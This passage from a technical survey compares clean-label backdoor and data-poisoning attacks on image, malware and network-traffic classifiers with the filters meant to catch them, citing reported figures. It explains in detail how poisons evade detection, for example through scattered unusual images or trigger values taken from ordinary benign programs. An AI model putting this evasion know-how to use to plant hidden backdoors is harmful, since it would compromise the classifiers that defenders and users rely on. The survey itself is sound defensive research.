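EPIC stopped nearly all the attacks, and with 10% medoids it lowered accuracy by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. In a 40-epoch trial at ε = 8, Deep k-NN only lowered attack success from 25% to 21%. Another defence, which generates poisons during training so that the network learns to resist them, was about as effective as EPIC but took roughly six times as long.

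In transfer learning with ε = 8, EPIC also reduced Bullseye Polytope's success from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy. EPIC reduced the success of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that also uses gradient matching, from 78.54% to 11.55%.

These figures show that the attacks failed, but not why. Yang and colleagues do not report attack success after deleting the same number of images at random. In Han and colleagues' trials, EPIC deleted only about 60 of 500 poisons. If only 40 poisons matter, EPIC could have deleted all of them or almost none, and the published counts do not distinguish effective poisons from the rest.

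Yang and colleagues also prove that if EPIC's deletions change the overall gradient only slightly, the training loss falls almost as it would on the full data. The theorem does not cover accuracy on new images or the chance of deleting a poison.

The accuracy results did not carry over to small datasets. De Gaspari and colleagues tested EPIC in transfer learning with only 50 images per class. No attack succeeded, but accuracy fell from 89.45% to between 70% and 74% with 10% or 20% medoids. With 30%, it fell to between 16% and 33%, which is too low for the model to be useful. Yang and colleagues had trained the last layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which the feature extractor had already been trained on. Each class therefore had 5,000 images and could lose isolated ones every epoch for much longer than a class of 50.

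An attacker who knows about EPIC could try to make effective poisons with similar gradients, so that none of them is isolated. Two would be enough to protect each other, as in the example with gradients of 5 and 5.1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that making poisons whose gradients stay similar throughout training would take a great deal of computation and might make them less effective. They also argue that starting from similar base images does not produce the necessary clusters, and leave a more careful choice of base images to future work. Their threat model allows the attacker to know the defence, but they tested no poisons made to evade it.

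## Why tests built for mislabelled backdoors miss clean-label ones

Researchers introduced activation clustering and spectral signatures in 2018 in response to mislabelled backdoors, and these filters had near-perfect results at the time. Wrong labels leave a trace that correct labels may not. Some correctly labelled backdoors get past the filters by staying among their own class in feature space, as gradient-matching poisons can.

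### One label, two groups

To plant a mislabelled backdoor, an attacker might add a small mark to photographs of cars as the trigger, label them "cat" and put them in the training set. The label "cat" then covers both real cats and marked cars. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) points out that the network classifies the two groups on different evidence. It recognises real cats by their cat features, and marked cars by their car features together with the mark. The network must also tell ordinary cars from cats, so it keeps them apart in feature space, and the marked cars stay near the ordinary ones.

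Chen and colleagues saw this in a classifier of handwritten digits. They merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and added marked 4s, 5s and 6s under the same label. The marked digits lay close to the genuine 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from one another, probably because the network never had to distinguish them.

*Activation clustering* trains a network on the suspect data and records its last hidden layer's output for each image. For each label, it compresses these vectors to ten dimensions and divides them into two clusters with k-means, which tries to minimise the total squared distance from the images to their cluster's average. With a tenth of each digit class poisoned, the two clusters separated mislabelled poisons from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender has to judge whether one of them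 is poisoned. A very small cluster is suspicious, because clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30. A slower check retrains the network without one of the clusters and classifies the images that were left out. Marked cars are classified as cars, which exposes their false label, but correctly labelled poisons would mostly be classified under the label they already have, so the check would not flag them.

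Tran, Li and Mądry introduced the *spectral signatures* method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The method finds the direction in feature space along which the images of a class vary most, and scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. It then deletes the highest-scoring images, removing 1.5 times the maximum number of poisons the defender expects. In the main trials, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled poisons to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. The filter deleted every poison in nine of 16 trials and left at most 57 in the others. After retraining, the backdoor had almost no effect. The network had learned the backdoor least well in the trial with 57 leftover poisons, so the filter seems to detect a poison partly because the network has learned its trigger.

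### How large the shift has to be

Both filters depend on the poisons stretching their class in some direction. Let π be the poisons' share of the class (called a in the centroid formula), and let Δ be the difference between the poisons' average feature vector and the clean images' average. As before, these averages lie (1 − π)‖Δ‖ and π‖Δ‖ from the centroid. Weighting the squared distances by the size of each group gives

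(1 − π) · π²‖Δ‖² + π · (1 − π)²‖Δ‖² = π(1 − π)‖Δ‖²

This is the variance that the poisons add along Δ, on top of the ordinary variance within each group. They add no variance perpendicular to Δ.

The last column of the table is calculated assuming that both groups follow a bell curve along Δ with standard deviation σ. It shows how many poisons the spectral score would catch if the defender knew the direction of Δ and deleted 1.5 times as many images as there are poisons.

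| Poisons' share of the class | Shift | Added variance | Poisons caught if the direction is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6σ | 3.24σ² | over 99% |
| 10% | 1σ | 0.09σ² | about 28% |
| 1% | 2σ | 0.04σ² | about 30% |
| 1% | 6σ | 0.36σ² | over 99% |

In the first row, the variance along Δ more than quadruples, so the filter will probably pick Δ. When 10% of the images are shifted by only one standard deviation, the variance rises by 9%, and the filter will miss Δ if the clean images vary slightly more in any other direction. Even knowing Δ would not help much, because the two groups overlap.

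Poisons can also go undetected when they make up only a small share of the images. In the last row, the poisons are well separated from the clean images along Δ, but there are too few of them to make Δ the direction of greatest variation. The defender therefore examines a different direction, along which the poisons may not stand out.

K-means faces a similar comparison. Splitting the poisons from the clean images lowers the average squared distance by π(1 − π)‖Δ‖², while cutting a single bell-shaped cloud in half lowers it by about 64% of the variance along the cut. If the clean images vary by σ² in every direction, 3.24σ² easily beats 0.64σ², but 0.09σ² does not. K-means would then cut the clean images roughly in half, and the equal sizes of the clusters would suggest a clean class. (Compressing the vectors first changes the exact threshold but not the outcome in these examples.)

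Measurements by Tran and colleagues show that mislabelled poisons can come close to the first row. In one trial, adding 500 marked cars to 5,000 cats moved the class average by 7.34 units. The poisons made up one eleventh of the class, so their average must have been about 81 units from that of the cats. The published singular values imply that the cats' standard deviation was about 14 units in their most variable direction, so the two averages were more than five standard deviations apart. Adding the cars also roughly tripled the largest variance in the class.

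Tran and colleagues also prove that the poisons are separable whenever ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/π, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If the poison share π is 10%, the shift must be at least 7.7σ, and if it is 1%, at least 24.5σ. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The marked cars fell short of it, yet the paper reports a clear separation between the scores of poisoned and clean images.

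### Why a correct label makes the attack harder

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) first showed how wrong labels can reveal a backdoor. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them mislabelled poisons, by how poorly each image fitted its label. The top 300 contained only about 20 of the 100 poisons, but 300 images chosen at random would contain fewer than one on average. Anyone looking through the top 300 would also see that some of the labels were plainly wrong.

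An attacker can avoid mislabelling by putting the trigger only on images that already have the right label, but this barely works. Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of a class in this way, and the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *Narcissus* that an attack of this kind needed to poison about 70% of the class. The features that keep a poison among its own class also make the trigger redundant, because a network can recognise a bird by its bird features without learning the trigger.

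Turner and colleagues altered the images slightly to make them harder to classify, then added the trigger. The attack worked with 300 poisons, or 6% of the class, even when the trigger was faint. During training, the network's loss on these poisons was as low as on clean images, but it stayed high on the same images without the trigger. The network was therefore recognising the poisons mainly by the trigger.

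Nothing in this design keeps Δ small. The alterations make the images look less like the rest of their class to a network, and the victim's network then learns to recognise them all by one shared pattern. *HaS-Nets* (2020), which presents another defence, describes the features of poisons from one version of the attack as highly inconsistent. If 6% of the images were poisons, a shift of just over four standard deviations would double the variance along Δ. The loss-based filter that Turner and colleagues used on mislabelled poisons would probably rank many clean-label ones highly too, since the attacker has deliberately raised their loss. The attack's main protection is that a person checking the images would see birds labelled "bird".

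### The hidden trigger

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training data. It uses feature collision to give each poison nearly the same features as a picture from another class with the trigger pasted onto it. For instance, a poisoned picture of a terrier still looks like a terrier, but its features resemble those of a slot machine with the trigger. A network that learns to label the poison as a terrier will tend to label slot machines with the trigger as terriers too.

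Saha and colleagues tried this on ten pairs of ImageNet categories. The victim froze most of AlexNet and retrained its last layer, with 100 poisons (ε = 16) among 800 clean images of the base class. Average accuracy on triggered images from the other category fell from 98.7% with a clean model to 43.7% with the poisoned one. Accuracy on ordinary images was still 98.2%.

By the variance argument, spectral signatures should have a good chance here. The poisons are 11% of their class, and a finished collision would put them near a different class. Saha and colleagues even told the filter which class was poisoned. It deleted 135 of the 900 images in each trial:

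| Pairs of categories | Poisons deleted, of 100 | Clean images deleted, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pairs | 0 | 135 |
| One pair | 8 | 127 |
| One pair | 55 | 80 |

The filter deleted no poisons in eight trials. If the poisons had been evenly mixed with the clean images, it would have deleted about 15 of them in each trial, as random deletion would. The poisons therefore consistently had lower scores than many clean images, so they must have been close to the class average along the direction the filter chose. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to poor separation between the poisons and clean images, but that can't fully account for this result.

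The most likely reason is that natural variation among the clean images, such as in pose or background, was larger in some other direction than the variation the poisons added along Δ. The filter would then measure that natural variation and delete unusual clean images. The poisons would look average in that direction, particularly because the attacker had moved them all toward the same group of triggered images. A nearest-neighbour vote, which ignores how much a class varies, might do better, but Saha and colleagues did not try one.

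### Fewer poisons, or odder ones

Narcissus poisons only a small share of the training data. Earlier attacks used an arbitrary trigger, so the network needed many poisoned examples to learn to associate it with a class. Zeng and colleagues instead optimise the trigger so that, to a network, it already resembles the base class, or in their words "points towards the inside of the target class". The attacker needs only examples of that class and some public images from related tasks.

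Poisoning 0.5% of the class, or 25 images in CIFAR-10, can be enough. On Tiny-ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the whole training set and achieved 85.81% success, compared with 1.72% for existing clean-label attacks at the same rate. When poisons make up 0.5% of the class, shifting them by six standard deviations adds only 0.18σ² to the variance. Adding σ² would take a shift of about 14 standard deviations.

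The trigger probably moves an image deeper into its own class rather than toward another, so comparing the image's label with those of its neighbours is unlikely to expose it. But all the poisons contain the same strong pattern, so a larger number of them could form a visible group. Zeng and colleagues also found that a filter based on image frequencies, which works outside feature space, could identify the basic version of their attack, but it failed once they limited the trigger to low frequencies.

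*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the trigger unchanged but chooses more carefully which images to poison. It uses a pretrained network to measure how far each image in the base class is from its nearest neighbours in that class, then adds the trigger to the most isolated ones. These images are harder to learn from their ordinary features, so the network relies more on the trigger. The attacker needs no images from any other class. The table shows attack success on a ResNet-18 with 10% of a CIFAR-10 class poisoned.

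| Trigger | Images chosen at random | Unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 45% | 92% |
| Blended pattern (Blended) | 38% | 53% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 61% | 81% |

Poisons chosen for being unusual can still be hard to find, because the variance term depends on the distance between the two groups' averages, and unusual images can lie on different sides of a class. Suppose the clean images are centred on (0, 0) and there are four poisons at (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5). Every poison is 5 units from the centre, but their average is (0, 0), so Δ is zero. The poisons widen the class in every direction instead of stretching it in one, and they give k-means no compact group to split off.

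The centroid test might catch more of the poisons, but it would also delete unusual, unpoisoned images. The poisons also may not stay scattered. If the victim's network learns to recognise them all by the same trigger, training could bring them together in feature space, though we can't tell how far from this argument alone.

### Four backdoors and five filters

Han and colleagues tested this directly in 2026 with Narcissus and the three versions of Wicked Oddities. They poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, or 500 images, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the images that remained after each filter. They measured attack success on the 9,000 test images from other classes. All figures are averages over ten runs.

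Besides activation clustering, they tested four other filters:

- SPECTRE rescales the features of a class to even out its natural variation, then looks for images that still stand out.
- Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images to the training data. They disrupt the learning of ordinary features but not of the trigger, so the images that the network still fits are suspects.
- FLARE clusters the network's abnormal activations from every hidden layer.
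- SAGE, Han and colleagues' own method, compares images with a few that an expert has already confirmed as clean or poisoned.

| Filter | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 94% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 76% | 90–94% |
| Confusion Training | 10% | 81% | 57% | 76% | 91–95% |
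| FLARE | 5% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 46–55% |
| SAGE | 13% | 27% | 46% | 34% | 93–95% |

The Narcissus results show that a backdoor can be detected even when its poisons are correctly labelled. Activation clustering cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 4%. It probably removed nearly all the poisons, because Zeng and colleagues needed only 25 for a working attack, and missing one in twenty here would have left that many.

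The filter may also have removed much of the base class. Test accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.2%, which would be a large loss if the filter had deleted little besides 500 poisons. Han and colleagues do not say how many images the filters deleted in the backdoor trials, so the precision is unknown.

The trials also used 20 times as many poisons as Narcissus needs. For the same shift, a 10% share adds about 18 times as much variance as a 0.5% share, so the poisons were easier to filter out. An attacker using 25 poisons might well get past activation clustering, but the comparison did not include such a small attack.

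Activation clustering did not work against Wicked Oddities. The retrained networks were almost as accurate as the undefended ones, so the defence probably deleted few images. Scattered poisons with a small average shift would produce this result, although Han and colleagues did not measure the shift.

SPECTRE had no effect on the patch trigger either, but it lowered the attack's success rate to 56% with the blended pattern and 76% with the wave. The attacker chose the images by the same rule for all three triggers, so the difference must come mainly from the trigger. A pattern spread across the whole picture may shift the features more than a small patch does. Activation clustering missed these poisons too, which suggests that natural variation hid the shift until SPECTRE evened out that variation.

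FLARE had the lowest attack success on all three versions of Wicked Oddities, but the resulting classifiers were only 46% to 55% accurate. Han and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the amount of clean data FLARE discarded.

SAGE gave the best balance between lowering attack success and preserving accuracy on Wicked Oddities. Unlike the other filters, it started with a few confirmed poisons, and its own designers ran the comparison. Its results are still evidence that these poisons differ from clean images in feature space, because it lowered attack success by roughly half or more in every case using features from a network that had never trained on the poisons.

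A wrong label does not guarantee detection either. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images do not separate well in feature space when the trigger is a single pixel. The type of trigger alone does not reliably predict whether a defence will work. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues calls spectral and activation filters effective against many dirty-label and patch-style poisons, but in Han and colleagues' trials, SPECTRE and Confusion Training did worst on the patch trigger.

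## Clean-label backdoors in malware and network-traffic classifiers

An image classifier learns its features from pixels, but many security classifiers start from a table of measurements. For a Windows program, these might include the file size and the number of web addresses in the file. For network traffic, they might include how many connections a computer made in 30 seconds and how many bytes it sent. The classifier labels each row benign or malicious. It is often an ensemble of decision trees, which has no penultimate layer and therefore no φ. The defender then has to look for poisons using the measurements themselves.

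### A trigger made of feature values

The trigger here is a set of values for a few features. The attacker gives harmless programs these values, and the programs enter the training set with the correct label, "benign". If the classifier learns to associate the values with that label, it will let through malware with the same values.

Severi, Meyer and colleagues introduced this attack in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020). They point out that security companies get much of their training data from services where anyone can upload a file and a set of antivirus engines labels it. An attacker can't choose the labels but can upload as many harmless programs as they like.

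The altered programs still have to run, which limits the features an attacker can change. Of the 2,351 features in EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, the researchers' tool could set only 17 on arbitrary files. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the stronger versions of this restricted attack made a tree-based classifier miss 41% to 44% of the malware that carried the trigger. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to network traffic, where the attacker can add connections but can't remove or change existing ones.

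### Why repeated values form clusters

All the poisoned programs have the same values for the trigger features. In traffic data the match is looser, because the added connections mix with the computer's existing traffic. Whether a detector detects this similarity depends on how many other features it uses.

If the features are independent and each has a variance of 1, the expected squared distance between two clean files is twice the number of features compared. Two poisons differ only on the features outside the trigger.

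| Features compared | Squared distance, two clean files | Squared distance, two poisons | Poisons closer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,351 | 4,702 | 4,668 | 0.4% |
| 32, including all 17 in the trigger | 64 | 30 | 32% |
| 4, all in the trigger | 8 | 0 | 100% |

Real features are correlated, so the exact numbers don't carry over, but the shared values clearly get lost among thousands of others.

Poisons made by feature collision or gradient matching don't have this weakness in their pixels, because the attacker optimises each image separately. Two poisoned frogs need not have the same value at any pixel, so no selection of pixels would make them cluster. They may still cluster in φ if they all collide with the same target, but gradient matching doesn't require them to collide with it. An image backdoor with a fixed patch does repeat pixel values, but the defender has no obvious way to guess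 which pixels to check. With tabular data, the defender can start with the features that matter most to the classifier, because an effective trigger usually depends on them.

In the 2020 malware study, Severi and colleagues tested this with Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and treats points that are quickly separated from the rest as outliers. It found about 1% of the poisons when run on all the features. When run on only the 32 most important features, it found all 6,000 poisons in the attack where each trigger value was chosen separately, but it also removed about 4% to 5% of the clean benign files. The attack's success rate against the tree-based classifier fell below 1%.

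The other two filters did much worse on the same 32 features. Spectral signatures removed about 16% of these poisons from the tree-based classifier's data while deleting 15% of the benign files, about the same as random deletion. HDBSCAN, a clustering method, found 56% to 64% of the poisons but deleted about a third of the clean benign files.

Isolation Forest failed when the attacker used values that already occur together in benign programs. It removed 204 of the 6,000 poisons (3.4%) and about 3% of the clean benign files, so it was no better than chance. When values are chosen separately, three or four features are often enough to produce a combination that no clean file has. Hundreds or thousands of clean files can share a combination taken from real programs, so the poisons fall in a region that is already dense. Abbasi and colleagues similarly describe clean-label image poisons as lying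 on or near the legitimate data. The trigger built from co-occurring values was less conspicuous but also weaker, succeeding on only 17% of the malware.

### Clustering in a few features

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, designed a defence that looks for clusters of poisons in a small set of features. It works with any type of classifier and needs no verified clean examples. It does assume that every poison has the label "benign", that the trigger uses important features, and that poisons are few enough for the largest cluster of benign rows to be clean. The defence has five steps:

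1. Fit a decision tree to part of the data and rank the features by how well they separate benign from malicious rows. Keep the top 4 of 1,152 features for traffic, or the top 16 of 2,351 for malware.
2. Cluster the benign rows on those features with OPTICS, which finds dense regions without being told how many there are. One traffic trial produced about 700.
3. Train a model on the largest cluster and all the malicious rows.
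4. Measure the model's average loss on each remaining cluster. Add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training data, and retrain.
5. Repeat step 4 until the training data includes 80% of the clusters, and treat the rest as suspicious.

The scoring is necessary because clustering alone doesn't identify the poisoned clusters. A model trained without poisons should have a high loss on them, and training on more clean clusters should not lower that loss much. Severi and colleagues checked this in one traffic trial by adding different clusters to the training data one at a time. The loss on the poisoned cluster barely changed until they added that cluster. Training a separate model for every cluster would take too long, so the defence adds them in batches.

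A clean cluster of unusual programs can also have a high loss, so deleting every suspicious cluster may discard useful data. The defender can instead *patch* the rows in those clusters, replacing only their most important features with values drawn at random from the accepted clusters. Severi and colleagues also tried a narrower definition of "suspicious", based on unusual changes in a cluster's loss after the model has trained on it.

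### Results on botnet traffic

The traffic trials used CTU-13, a recording of a university network that includes computers infected with the Neris botnet. Almost all the traffic is benign, so a classifier can be 99.9% accurate and still miss many infections. The table therefore gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on malicious traffic. The classifier, a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, had an F1 score of 95.9% on clean data in the 2023 study.

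| Poisons' share of training data | Attack success, no defence | After deletion | F1 | After patching | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 85.9% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 94.8% | 11.0% | 93.2% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 95.4% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0% | 87.1% | 9.3% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 95.3% |

Deletion clearly worked by finding the poisons, since at most 2.7% of them were left. But F1 scores fall by about ten points in two rows and hardly at all in others. The drop is unrelated to the number of poisons, so it probably depends on which clean clusters the defence discards.

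Deletion lowered F1 far more for a neural network, from 92.7% on clean data to between 46% and 65%, and left 11% to 32% of the poisons in place. The F1 range of 86% to 97% that Severi and colleagues quote covers only gradient boosting. The defence can be applied to any type of classifier, as they claim, but it does not work equally well on all of them.

The defence also worked poorly against a stealthier trigger, in which the attacker gives the less important details of the added connections values typical of benign traffic. Between 31% and 65% of these poisons remained in the gradient-boosting data when the defence stopped at 80% of the clusters. The narrower, loss-based rule kept F1 at about 97%, but the stealthy attack still succeeded 36% to 46% of the time after deletion, compared with 30% to 62% without a defence.

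In a shorter version of the defence paper, Severi, Boboila and colleagues ran three older filters on the neural network's hidden features, and none offered an alternative. With 5% of the data poisoned, spectral signatures deleted 1,000 rows, of which 54 were poisons. Random deletion would have removed about 50 poisons. SPECTRE did slightly better than chance in the trials it completed, but it often failed to finish. Activation clustering flagged groups of 20 to 100 rows and never identified the poisons. The researchers suspect that small, fully connected networks arrange their features differently from the image networks these filters were designed for.

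All the evidence for the defence on network traffic comes from one botnet in one dataset, and the research group that developed the defence also designed the attack. The group had shown that the attack works on two other traffic datasets, but it did not test the defence on them.

### Results on malware

For malware, Severi and colleagues trained LightGBM, a tree-based classifier, on a tenth of EMBER and ran each attack setting twice. The table shows attack success before and after deleting the clusters that the loss-based rule selected.

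| Poisons' share of training data | Values chosen separately: before | After | Values that occur together: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 6.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 98.7% | 7.0% | 49.0% | 1.5% |

The last column is encouraging because none of the filters from 2020 could isolate this kind of poison. The remaining success rates are also nearly the same whether the attacker poisoned 0.5% or 4% of the data. Leftover poisons would probably have had more effect at 4%, so the remaining errors may come mostly from malware whose trigger values make it look more benign to any model.

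The defence also increased false alarms. After deletion, the classifier flagged 2.0% to 2.4% of benign programs as malware, compared with 1.1% for the clean model in the 2020 study. That model had ten times as much training data, so the defence may not be responsible for the whole difference. Even one extra percentage point matters to a security company, because every false alarm can block a customer's legitimate software.

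Patching kept false alarms below 2% but did not stop the attack. With 2% of the data poisoned and separately chosen values, attack success was 68% after applying the 80% rule and then patching, compared with 59% without any defence. Patching may leave part of the trigger in place, and rows with randomly mixed values might train the classifier to label odd combinations as benign.

An attacker who knows about the defence could use less important features or spread the poisons over many clusters. Severi and colleagues argue that either change would probably weaken the attack, but they did not test this claim.

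### Rare values and ordinary ones

A separate group has since measured how much the choice of trigger values affects detection. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) kept the trigger's features fixed and compared eight ways of choosing their values. They used LightGBM on samples from EMBER and its 2024 successor, and poisoned 1% of the training data. For detection, they ran Isolation Forest, HDBSCAN and spectral signatures on 32 features. The table gives the Isolation Forest results for three of the eight strategies, averaged over three runs. In these runs, the attacker poisoned benign programs that resemble malware.

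| Trigger values | EMBER 2018: attack success | Poisons found | EMBER 2024: attack success | Poisons found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in the data | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Often found together in benign programs | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Taken from a typical benign program | 43% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

Attack success here is the rate without any filtering. The filter was set to treat 2% of the data as outliers, so random deletion would find about 2% of the poisons, and the filter does essentially no better than that against the last two strategies. Ordinary values weaken the attack somewhat. On the older dataset, they lower its success by 11 percentage points, but the filter goes from finding all the poisons to finding none. Two of the strategies that Utomo and colleagues introduced also kept success between 79% and 99%, while Isolation Forest found between 1% and 29% of the poisons.

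The choice of programs to poison also mattered. When the attacker picked benign programs at random from the 2024 data, triggers with rare values succeeded only 16% of the time, but Isolation Forest still found every poison, so a trigger can be easy to detect and still be weak.

The other two detectors mostly showed the same pattern. Spectral signatures found 59% to 98% of the poisons with the most conspicuous values, compared with 1% to 10% for the two new strategies. The first figure is much better than the method's chance-level result in 2020, possibly because Utomo and colleagues first rescaled the features to a common range of variation. Rescaling stops features measured in large numbers, such as file size, from dominating the direction of greatest variance. HDBSCAN found more of the less conspicuous poisons than the other two detectors did, at 27% to 44%, but Utomo and colleagues do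 not report how many clean programs it deleted.

Utomo and colleagues changed only the feature tables and did not build working programs with these triggers. They also did not retrain the classifier after filtering, so the figures don't show whether finding 44% of the poisons would stop an attack. They did not test the iterative clustering defence either, so the evidence that it works against values that occur together still comes from its designers' own trials with EMBER.

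## Independent feature extractors and a few verified examples

A poison that is easy to find in one network's features can be impossible to find in another's. A defender can usually choose among the network the victim will build on, one trained on the suspect data, and an unrelated one downloaded from the web. Some defenders also have a few images that an expert has already checked, which give a test a more reliable reference than class labels.

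### The network the attack was built for

An attacker computes a collision for a particular feature extractor. Zhu and colleagues point out that a poison close to the target in one extractor's feature space may not be close in another's, and that poisons which collide with the target in the attacker's substitute networks will probably not collide with it in an unknown network.

In the two-dimensional example, the attacker's φ put one poison at (3, 0.1), and a vote of its three nearest neighbours deleted it. Suppose an unrelated network places that poison at (0.5, 1), the other poison at (0.4, −1), and the clean images where they were. The first poison, which is correctly labelled "frog", now has the other poison and the two clean frogs as its three nearest neighbours. All three are also labelled "frog", so the test keeps it.

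The attack can therefore be detected in the same extractor it exploits. A victim who plans to freeze a pretrained φ should run the label test in that φ, and one who plans to fine-tune should run it with the pretrained weights, before the poisons have affected them. The test will miss collisions built for other networks, but the low transfer rates showed that those rarely work on this victim.

Someone who publishes a dataset for others to train on has a harder problem, because they don't know which φ their users will choose. Testing in several popular networks would help, but the attacker may have used the same networks to make the poisons. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that an attacker can collect many standard pretrained models and make poisons that collide in all of them.

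None of this helps a victim who trains from scratch and has no φ to test in.

### Changing the features and keeping the test

Dey and Islam measured how much the choice of network matters. They ran the same tests on the same CIFAR-10 images and changed only the source of the features. They used the FLIP attack, with 3% of the labels changed.

One of their tests scores an image by the share of its neighbours with a different label, and the other compares the image with the trimmed centroids of all the classes. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a filter's average precision as it deletes further down its ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.03 here.

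| Source of the features | Neighbours, trucks as deer | Neighbours, dogs as cats | Centroids, trucks as deer | Centroids, dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32 trained on correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

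DINOv2 is a public image network whose training used no labels. Switching to its small version raised the centroid test's score by 0.71 for trucks and 0.69 for dogs. The last row is a control, since a defender with correct labels would have nothing to look for. It shows that a ResNet-32 can have excellent features for this task. Training on the wrong labels ruins them, because the network moves the mislabelled images toward the classes on their labels.

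The frozen network also saves time. Computing its features took about 8% as long as training the victim once, whereas a test that uses the poisoned model's features cannot begin until that model has been fully trained.

The same gain is unlikely against clean-label poisons. A good image network places a dog labelled "cat" among the dogs, so the wrong label stands out. But a poisoned frog image still shows a frog and is labelled "frog", so DINOv2 will presumably place it among the frogs, where the label looks right. The better a network is at ignoring small changes to pixels, the less a label test on its features can detect such poisons. Dey and Islam tested only label flips, so we don't yet know how well DINOv2 would work against collision or gradient-matching poisons.

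They also question whether their result generalizes, because DINOv2 already classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly by nearest neighbours, and its features might be much less useful for medical scans or satellite pictures.

An attacker can use a public network too. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose flips that would score low on the centroid test, that test found only 1.4% of them in the dogs-as-cats attack. The neighbour test, which had the worse scores in the table, still found 58.5%.

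### When the poisoned network is the better choice

Tests that ignore labels can perform worse on features from an independent network. Within the class "cat", activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's, where chance is 0.5. Dey and Islam explain that the poisoned model separates the poisons from the rest of the class as it learns the backdoor, and that a network that never learned the backdoor need not separate them.

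In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the poisoned network, together with 30 verified clean images per class. For each suspect image, their method finds the weighted average of the clean images in its class that is closest to it in feature space, then subtracts that average to get the *residual*. In the two-dimensional example, with the clean frogs at (0, 2) and (0, −2) as references, a frog at (0, 1) has a residual of zero. The poisons at (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1) both have a residual of (3, 0).

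The method looks for a class in which many residuals share a direction, then deletes the images whose residuals extend unusually far in that direction. It sets the cut-off from the clean images' residuals. A large residual alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because 30 images can't represent every kind of frog.

On each of three datasets, SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisons and flagged fewer than 2% of the clean images, averaged over attacks. Four of the twelve attacks tested were clean-label backdoors, but three of these were too weak on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet to be included there, so most of the clean-label evidence comes from CIFAR-10. None of the twelve was triggerless. SCR works only when the poisons share a direction. Poisons that collide with a single target might meet this condition, but those made by gradient matching might not.

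### How clean the clean images have to be

Many defences need verified images. *SCR* uses 30 per class, and *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) suggests about ten. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng and colleagues tested five defences after replacing some of the images in their clean sets with poisoned or mislabelled ones.

| Defence | Measure | All images clean | Poisons mixed in | Result with poisons | No defence or guessing |
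|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (finds poisons) | poisons found | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD (finds backdoored networks) | AUROC | 99.92% | 10 of 1,000 | 62.78% | 50% |
| I-BAU (removes backdoors) | attack success | 12.58% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| Neural Cleanse (removes backdoors) | attack success | 18.83% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net (resists wrong labels) | test accuracy | 91.18% | 20 of 100 | 81.84% | 69.99% |

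According to the paper's abstract, the five defences deteriorate dramatically when poisons make up less than 1% of the set, and Han and colleagues repeat the claim. The table supports it only for I-BAU. Two others failed at exactly 1%. Neural Cleanse's set contained 3% poisons, and MW-Net's contained 20%, though MW-Net still did much better than no defence. The frequency detector's result is still striking, because a single bad image made it useless.

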